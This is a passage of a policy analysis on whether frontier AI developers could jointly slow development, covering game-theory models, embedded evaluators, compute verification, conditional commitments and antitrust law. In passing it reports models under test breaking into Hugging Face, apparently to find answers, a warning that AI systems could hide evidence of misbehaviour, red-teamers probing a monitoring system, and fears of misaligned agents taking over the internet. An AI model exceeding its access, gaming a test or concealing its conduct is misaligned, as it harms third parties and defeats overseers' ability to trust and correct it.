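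Faster detection doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months earlier, models a race in which stopping is permanent, news of a stop arrives after a random delay, and each firm fears that its rival is irrational and will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks quickly as trust grows.

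In their illustration, each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, on average, the firms can still agree to stop together. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so the joint stop fails. Below about 0.56, a firm is better off stopping first. Such slight trust is enough only because a safe stop in this example is worth more than eight times an endless race. Some extra openness could therefore leave an arrangement worse off than either secrecy or near-instant disclosure.

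### The race to the top

Amodei has an informal theory of how competition could produce restraint, which relies more on rewards for responsible companies than on fear of disaster. His September essay describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

In the November essay, Amodei describes how he thinks responsible practices spread between companies. Many recruits join Anthropic because of one such practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He believes a leading company can do more than a follower to raise its rivals' standards, but concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He also accepts that commercial competition drives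 a real race to the bottom.

In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a reward for caution would reduce *α*, the profit a firm gains by advancing its own capability. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a small drop in *α*, from 2 to just under 1.8, would be enough for the hazard to exceed the upper cutoff, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

But the practices that attract recruits may have little to do with speed. A rival can copy a published safety method and keep developing as fast as before. If it slows down, it has a weaker model to offer customers and less advanced work to offer researchers, who may prefer a company that kept its pace. The mechanism is therefore more plausible for common standards than for a speed limit.

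The evidence for the race to the top is thin. Amodei has an interest in the theory because it justifies his company's existence, and he doesn't say how many practices have spread this way. Rivals may also have adopted some of them because of public pressure or new laws. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, reported that nine of the 12 leading companies had set thresholds for when a model warrants caution, then moved them as competition grew. The spread of these thresholds fits the theory, but the later changes suggest that companies can widely adopt a practice and still weaken it when it puts them at a disadvantage.

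Economists disagree about how much one company's example would slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's main scenario, which has three developers, one developer adopting the best common pace alone would reduce risk by only 27% as much as a rule for all three. A small slowdown by one developer could make the others speed up if the commercial prize is worth less than three times what each company would have without it.

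### How well the assumptions fit the AI industry

Fudenberg and Koh assume that there are only two firms, that both know where the safety threshold is and agree about the danger, and that no new firms enter. None of these assumptions quite holds for AI.

The restriction to two firms is perhaps the easiest to defend. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If a third company does keep pace, restraint could become much harder. In Gan's model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough accumulated hazard. The minimum reduction is 0.050 with two developers, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. These figures assume that each developer's share of the danger shrinks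 as the field grows. If each adds a fixed amount instead, individual developers may slow down in a larger field, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

A large number of firms need not prevent cooperation, however. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that their argument for stopping extends to any number of firms if every firm sees each stop immediately and knows that the others are rational. The last firm still racing would prefer to stop, so the firm before it can stop safely, and so on back to the first. This reasoning could fail if one firm is slow to notice a stop.

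The assumption of a known threshold is much less realistic. No instrument measures how far capability is ahead of safety, and companies sometimes find out from accidents. In 2026, OpenAI tested some of its models on finding and exploiting software flaws, and the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one of them was a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The breach also counts against the version of the theoretical model with a lag, which assumes that only deployed AI is dangerous. If undeployed AI can cause a disaster too, a firm that races in secret takes on the extra risk immediately. This makes cheating less attractive, but it also exposes the firm's rivals to a danger they can't see.

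Safety may not advance at a fixed speed either. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. A developer could similarly justify pressing on today by arguing that the next model will teach even more. Amodei disagrees because he thinks current models already offer researchers an enormous amount to learn. But two companies that disagreed about this would also disagree about what pace was safe, and each could sincerely accuse the other of not keeping to it.

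Disagreement about the size of the danger may be the most serious problem. Gan lists estimates that range from 75%, for development at full speed with very little safety effort, to medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The estimates don't all cover the same events or period, but differences this large would put people on opposite sides of Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs. Even the employees who signed the July statement disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google, one of the signers, wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

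Suppose that, in the worked case, one firm believes the constant hazard is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.9. The optimistic firm values racing at 1/2.4 = 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races whatever its rival does. The worried firm values pacing more highly, but at a hazard of 0.9 its best reply to a rival that always races is to race as well. One optimistic firm is therefore enough to start a race, and shared danger can enforce restraint only if both firms believe in it.

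Another difficulty is that slowing the frontier makes it easier for new companies to reach. This does no harm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the only other firm is a follower that starts pacing once it has caught up. A new company might not start pacing, and it would also take some of the profits that make the existing firms want to avoid a disaster.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates that a country six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. About 81% of the follower's progress would at first come from ideas spreading from the leader. Because both countries keep adding computing power during a pause, the catch-up time falls to 5.7 months after two years, which leaves less time to respond to a secret advance. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain a pause voluntarily for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring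 extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain, and even when a pause is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

### What a precedent would change

The firms' expectations of each other determine the outcome between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs. A tested precedent could change that outcome, even if it left every firm's payoffs the same, by giving each firm a reason to expect restraint from the others. Without one, the most obvious guide to what a rival will do is that it is racing now.

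A precedent would matter much less outside that range. Below the lower cutoff, a company would still do better by racing, even if it had seen a dozen arrangements succeed. Above the upper cutoff, a company has reason to slow down at times even if it expects no help from its rival.

Even in the middle, a lack of precedent may be easier to overcome than it sounds. The leader with a lead of 0.1 needed only a 17% chance that its rival would join, and if the rival did, the two would have set the precedent themselves. But this depends on the lead being small and on each firm quickly seeing what the other is doing. A company with a large lead, or one that can't see inside its rival's laboratories, would need much stronger reasons for confidence. A trial that showed how quickly outsiders can detect hidden progress would be especially useful to such a company, because the delay in detection affects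 both whether pacing could last and whether anyone expects it to.

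## The view that the parts must be tested first

People who hold the third view expect companies and governments to want several trials before they commit to the whole arrangement, including one of how quickly outsiders can detect hidden progress. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the best-known statement of a view close to this one.

### What the July letter asked for

The signatories wanted tools for pacing but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause. The Decoder reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

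Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quoted an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, and noted that Musk's company was missing. The letter is therefore better evidence of worry among senior researchers than of opinion across the industry.

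In their published comments, the signatories agreed on little beyond the need to prepare. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks too serious for voluntary commitments and wanted binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he distrusts what governments might do with such powerful technology.

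They also disagreed about the tools. OpenAI's Jason Wolfe would begin with more openness in the United States about training and internal use, while his colleague Brandon Houghton warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work out of sight. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Dawn Song of Meta came closest to the third view. She argued that nobody can safely invent a pacing system during a crisis, so people must research, test and build it beforehand.

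### Incident reports

Reporting incidents is an easy first step because a developer can tell others when one of its models has done something dangerous without slowing its training. The Hugging Face breach shows why outsiders would want such reports. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and called in law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. The news then prompted a series of admissions about similar misbehaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

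Incident reports mainly reduce uncertainty about the gain if everyone complies. Companies that disagree about the danger can fall on opposite sides of Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, and a shared record of failures would give them the same evidence to argue over. Governments could also share reports across borders, for instance through an incident channel between the United States and China. Reporting hardly changes the first-mover loss, because nobody has slowed down.

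Honest reporting can still hurt the company that does it. ITPro reported that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A company that expects its reports to be used against it in court may write fewer of them. It also cannot report incidents it has missed, and METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour.

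### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could find some of what a company misses or leaves out. In October 2026, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Newer evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

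OpenAI's version is more limited. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November are short pilots. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

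Evaluators with full access could tell whether a company was following its own rules, including whether it had kept a new model out of AI research during a waiting period, which counting chips would not reveal. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, pointed out that none of OpenAI's four pilots covers whether the company keeps its safety commitments, so a rival would learn little from them about whether OpenAI was really slowing down.

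Earlier reviews show that outside evaluators can get useful access to AI developers, but that this access can be incomplete and could easily be lost. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so four rivals have already accepted brief outside scrutiny. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The investigators stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

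Money is part of that problem. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. An evaluator with its own money can meet that condition more easily, and METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company's own researchers will be the main readers of the evaluator Goodfire's work, and thezvi thought the job looked a lot like contract work. Even a well-funded evaluator needs the company's invitation, unlike a bank supervisor, which the bank cannot choose.

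Evaluators can reduce the first-mover loss by shortening the time a rival can race unseen. However, admitting them mostly benefits other companies. METR's team at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI from it. If only one company admits evaluators, it learns how much trouble they cause but isn't protected until its rivals admit them too.

Publishing too much also carries a risk. In a separate study, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed many of the details. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said they were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That explanation serves Anthropic's interests, but it also fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more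 about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

### Checking large training runs

An agreement between governments could not depend on a company's willingness to let inspectors in. Most proposals for verifying such an agreement focus on chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them working together. Inspectors have several ways to check that a data centre is not hosting such a run, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes three of them.

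In compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of workloads and shows that the declared jobs used most of the available chip-hours. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm that 90% of those hours were used to serve customers, the remaining 7.2 million could have supported a hidden training run on at most 10,000 chips for the month. To check that the register is accurate, inspectors can repeat a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. Operators can also divide chips into small groups with slow connections between them. These groups can still serve customers, but they cannot exchange updates fast enough to train one large model together.

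Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, assessed which parts of a verification system are technically feasible today. They think inspectors could prevent violations at declared sites by using cameras, measuring power and network activity, and repeating workloads. This conclusion depends on a drastic fallback, in which inspectors switch off the chips if they cannot establish what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten also think governments could track new chips from the factory, because a handful of companies control the supply. One firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three make the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

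Finding chips that are already hidden is much harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it traced 15.7 million to their owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably do better. But the search gets harder as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, because smaller data centres then matter too. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which may be bigger than the technical ones.

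Limits on research would be harder still to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a complete treaty that combines controls on chips with restrictions on research, to halt dangerous advances while leaving current applications available. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses features of AI research that affect how inspectors could police such restrictions. Testing new ideas takes computing power, and few people can currently push the frontier forward, so inspectors could monitor both. If AI systems take over the research, monitoring the people will be less useful.

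Like evaluators, these methods reduce the first-mover loss by giving an honest party time to respond. They must be better when rivals are closer, so verification that satisfies a leader who is far ahead may not satisfy one with a close rival. In Gan's example, a country six months behind but with equal computing power would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from secret development would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

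### Promises that take effect together

A conditional commitment deals with the first-mover loss. One signatory of the July letter, Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic, wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." A developer with that worry could sign a promise that binds nobody until a stated number of named companies have signed.

Suppose three developers choose between switching and racing. The payoffs extend those of the earlier two-developer game, and are equally illustrative.

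| Other developers that switch | Payoff from switching | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 3 |
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 |

If each of the other two developers is 50% likely to switch, independently, there is a 25% chance that both will and a 50% chance that only one will. Switching is then worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and racing is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.25. A developer will switch only if it thinks each rival is at least 73% likely to switch.

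Now suppose each developer can sign a promise that takes effect only if all three sign. If both rivals sign, the developer gets 4. If either refuses, everyone races and it gets 2. With the same 50% chances, signing is worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5, while refusing guarantees 2. The developer never loses by signing, however little it trusts the others. If it must spend 0.1 on lawyers and preparation whether or not the promise takes effect, signing is worthwhile only if it thinks each rival is at least 22% likely to sign, which is far below 73%.

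Such a promise can help even where trust could not. In the earlier game, with a transition cost of 0.5 and a 75% chance of success, a developer with a willing rival got 3 by racing and only 2.75 by joining. If the same figures apply to three developers and the promise takes effect only if all of them sign, no developer can refuse and still race against willing rivals. Refusing leaves everyone with 2, so signing for 2.75 is worthwhile. But once the promise is in force, a developer that could break it unnoticed would again gain 0.25 by doing so. The promise therefore needs evaluators or penalties to back it.

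The participation threshold is hard to choose. If all three must sign, any one can block the arrangement. If two are enough, the pair may end up with 1 each while the third races, which is worse for them than racing. A lower threshold makes sense only when the company left out is too far behind to exploit the others' restraint. Meta is one company that could hold out. On the day its chief scientist signed the July letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival companies for talking too much about doom, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

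A conditional commitment does not reduce uncertainty about the gain. In the same example, a developer that puts the chance of success below one half would refuse to sign even if it were certain that both rivals had signed.

### Trials with an exit clause

A time-limited trial is meant for that developer. Suppose it sees only a 40% chance that the arrangement will work. A permanent commitment by all three is then worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.7, less than the 2 from racing. If everyone can leave after a tenth of the period, a failed trial gives the developer 1 for that tenth and 2 for the rest, an average of 1.9. The transition cost is still 0.5, so the trial is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1.9 − 0.5 = 2.24, and the developer should join. The exit clause lowers the chance of success the developer needs from 50% to about 29%.

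This calculation assumes that the trial reveals whether the arrangement works, which is too generous. A few months would be enough to measure lost sales, disruption to research and the speed of detection, but not to tell whether slowing down had prevented a catastrophe, since most people would expect no catastrophe in that time anyway. Companies could look for indirect signs, such as whether safety researchers had fixed problems that they would otherwise have left in the next model.

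A fixed end date also weakens the trial. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a permanent race deters cheating, but it cannot do so if the race is due to resume next month. A review date on which the rules continue unless someone objects would be better. In Gan's model, countries decide at such dates whether to continue. If both use the pause for matched safety research that each can verify, cooperation remains possible for 25.5 months instead of about 19, because the research makes cooperating more valuable and a secret advance less tempting.

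States can also use exit clauses to end successful agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia's 2023 suspension of its participation in the New START nuclear treaty. Leaving an AI agreement could be more disruptive, because computing power would have kept growing while the agreement was in force, making the resumed race faster.

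### What one company cannot test

A single company can try out incident reports and evaluators on its own. It could also test verification in its own data centres, for example by asking staff to conceal a training run and timing how long inspectors take to find it. METR has done something similar with monitoring software. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for catching misbehaving models and had found several new weaknesses.

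A joint slowdown is different, and a trial by one developer could mislead observers. Suppose one of the three developers in the table pauses alone. If each of the other two expects the other to keep racing, it gets a payoff of 1 for pausing and 2 for racing, so both race. Each would pause if it expected the other to, because it would then get 4 for pausing and 3 for racing, but an observer of the trial might conclude that neither would ever accept restraint. Anthropic's solo waiting period could mislead observers in the same way.

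The smallest real test would involve at least two close rivals observing the same short waiting period, with evaluators inside each company. It would show whether each company complied and how soon its rivals could be sure of that. Compliance during a two-week wait, when companies give up little, would still be weak evidence about a wait of several months, when they could gain much more by cheating. A company that refuses to join a long joint slowdown until it has seen one succeed is setting a condition that cannot be met unless companies like it take part.

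### Whether there is time to test

Critics of step-by-step testing say that AI will advance faster than the tests. Events since September support them. Altman promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, and Apollo's four-month evaluation would end around the middle of March, so a partial trial of one component at one company would take about six months. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. In Gan's 18-month scenario, developers need about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only three more to reach the top, and three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. A four-month evaluation that began at the halfway point would finish after developers had reached the top.

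Waiting also makes some tools less effective. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track every new chip, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Every month without tracking adds to the number of chips inspectors would have to find.

Supporters of testing reply that developers and governments can build the tools in parallel now and decide later whether to use them. Song made this distinction in her comment on the July letter, and Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down. An unused chip register or an unsigned draft agreement is a very small burden compared with a year's delay to a frontier model. Preparation still carries risks, since evaluators may leak secrets and governments may misuse emergency powers, as several signatories feared. But it doesn't slow anyone down, so a developer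 can support it without first trusting its rivals.

Preparation can shorten the time between a decision to slow down and the slowdown itself, perhaps from years to weeks. Its weakness is that somebody would still have to make that decision before anyone had seen a joint slowdown work. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the companies behind the letter "could just stop", according to The Next Web.

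## The view that the proposed arrangement is not worth adopting

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made the same reply as Sinofsky. He said in September that the companies did not need the government's permission to slow down. Sacks thinks the arrangement would do harm even if every company complied, while Sanders and Casar reject it because they think it would do far too little. Both objections affect the chance of a switch, since Sacks advises the president, and Sanders and Casar will sit with the majority in the Congress that meets in January.

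### A moat around the leading companies

In August, Sacks attacked a proposal for an industry body that would test frontier models before release. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would queue for approval too. He added that US regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft, and that China would win if AI had to wait as long. When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they should restrain. He wrote that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

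In 2025 Sacks called loss of control a legitimate worry that companies were exaggerating, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he described the mood as "becoming a panic".

Trump is more dismissive. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* He also asked when any industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Infostart, reports that he thinks existing law enforcement and justice bodies provide enough protection and that new limits would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

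Trump expects strong rules to ruin the leading companies, whereas Sacks expects the rules to protect them. Both could be right about different rules. A yearly audit costs a large company little but may keep a small one out of the market, while a long halt could bankrupt a company that still has to pay for its data centres. Sacks's objection therefore applies best to milder options such as testing and common standards, which the leading companies would also find easiest to accept.

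The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a joint slowdown would protect incumbents. The leading companies lose money on the race, and a slowdown would let them spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them. The article suggests that the real targets are open-source models, which anyone can adapt and which compete with Anthropic and OpenAI on price. It compares Amodei's plan with American railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others.

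The railway comparison points to a real difficulty, because a cartel, like pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, lasts only if its members can quickly see when one of them breaks a promise. Evaluators would therefore also help a cartel if they reported training plans and release dates, but much less if they confirmed only that each company was following its safety rules.

The article's argument about motive is weaker, because it rests mostly on who would benefit. A company that wanted only a cartel would have no reason to slow down before its rivals agreed to, yet Anthropic delayed its next model and adopted a waiting period alone. If the leaders expect protection from newcomers, they will be more willing to switch to joint restraint, because they would gain more from it. But that expectation also makes officials more suspicious, and the companies need officials' help with anything competition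 law might forbid.

### How a fixed cost falls on small companies

Suppose audits, evaluators and lawyers cost every developer $50 million a year, whatever its size.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | 1% |
| $500 million | 10% |
| $50 million | 100% |

Delay has a similar effect. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month has a year to find customers or new investors. A three-month wait for an assessor uses up a quarter of that year, while a large company can cover its expenses for those three months from revenue.

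Some of the damage would be hard to reverse. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, argues that a small developer ordered to stop would lose its investors and engineers before it could win an appeal. But government restrictions don't always last. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks. A law creating a new agency would last longer, which appeals to its supporters and worries its critics.

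Users would also have to wait for useful products. Altman shares some of this concern. According to Infostart, he thinks the world should accept some negative consequences in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it as they choose.

### Thresholds and licensed assessors

The usual reply to the argument about small companies is to exempt them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, does this by dividing developers into tiers. According to Amuse on X, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also have to hire assessors licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

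A developer would enter the top tier only if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. If the $50 million in the example applied only to that tier, no company would pay more than 1% of its revenue. Most of the small custom models that worry Sacks would also be exempt.

Because a developer must pass both tests to enter the top tier, the exemption could let a well-funded newcomer with little revenue stay out, however powerful its models. The newcomer could then catch up while the leaders held back. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those users can download and strip of their safeguards.

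Licensing is meant to address the complaint that companies choose friendly evaluators. The American Conservative notes that the evaluator METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, got some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The bill sets rules on assessors' conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would study the assessor market every year.

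However, licensing could create the queue that Sacks predicts. Suppose three organisations qualify, each can complete four assessments a year, and developers need 18 a year. The backlog would grow by six a year, so after two years a developer joining the queue would wait a year. Amuse on X wants Congress to require published waiting times and to let developers carry valid evidence from one assessor to another. Ramzanali and Lenhart would go further and create an expert agency to promote competition and require safety tests.

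Trahan was reworking the bill in November to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, written by a law firm for companies considering one, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing or a bare agreement to restrict output, as illegal "per se", regardless of any good effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A court could see a joint slowdown as a bare agreement to restrict output, and then a safety justification would be unlikely to save it.

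Safety might not carry much weight under antitrust law's rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its defence that low bids would lead to unsafe work. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the ruling arguably stops courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

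Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical threat information from coordinating on pace or release dates. Together with Holland & Knight's analysis, it suggests roughly this ranking:

| What the companies do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Each slows down or admits evaluators on its own initiative | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| They share details of attacks, flaws and incidents | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and business plans |
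| They test models together or write safety standards | Often lawful, but doubtful if a standard shuts out rivals |
| They agree on checkpoints, release dates or training limits | Doubtful |
| They agree simply to slow down | At greatest risk, and possibly illegal per se |

Even a shared standard can raise problems. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may pass it.

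A company that restrains itself alone has little to fear from competition law but may lose ground to its rivals. A commitment to slow down only if its rivals do too would protect it from that loss, but would require several competitors to promise each other to go slowly, which is the conduct most likely to break the law. A statute imposing the same wait on every developer would avoid this legal problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing among themselves.

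US authorities have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption but open to narrower cooperation. On 15 September Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* noted that this was his personal opinion. Two days later Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust head, said officials were considering updating their guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI threats. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked for a meeting, according to Nylen (2026), in *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*.

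By October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In mid-November, most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance or a business review letter, which states whether the Justice Department intends to challenge a particular plan. The official position in the autumn was therefore that companies may cooperate on safety under existing law but should not expect permission to slow down together.

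Antitrust guidance would give developers only partial protection. According to Mondaq's analysis, guidance describes how the agencies mean to use their own powers, and private plaintiffs could still sue, although a court might find the guidance persuasive. Private plaintiffs who win US antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. At least one lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

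Some critics think the companies are using antitrust law as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Altman has said that companies should start work on safety measures without waiting for an "anti-trust exemption or legislation", as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. He meant steps such as safety cases and monitoring, which each company can take alone. His remark undermines any claim that the law prevents companies from starting, but it doesn't show that they could lawfully agree on a speed limit.

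### The case that pacing is too weak

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to WLRN, a summary of the proposal defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government. Sanders argues, as Häggström does, that slowing down is not enough. On this view, reaching a certain level of capability is itself dangerous, so reaching it a year later is of limited use.

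Common Dreams collected more specific criticisms of Amodei's November plan from several safety researchers. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, thought that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Arithmetic supports his view. If a developer used each model to build the next as soon as the wait ended, a 60-day wait would still allow six generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. A developer that now produces two generations a year could double its pace and obey either rule. Neither rule limits how much more capable each generation may be.

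Amodei proposes the checkpoint system to address that gap. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a future model might be. If so, a case-by-case system would approve models it should stop. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

Westover and Sheffield call this possible result regulatory capture, a term Sacks also uses, but they expect rules that fail to restrain the leading developers, whereas Sacks expects rules that burden those developers' competitors. A badly designed law could do both, by requiring paperwork that small companies can't afford and large ones can complete without changing their plans.

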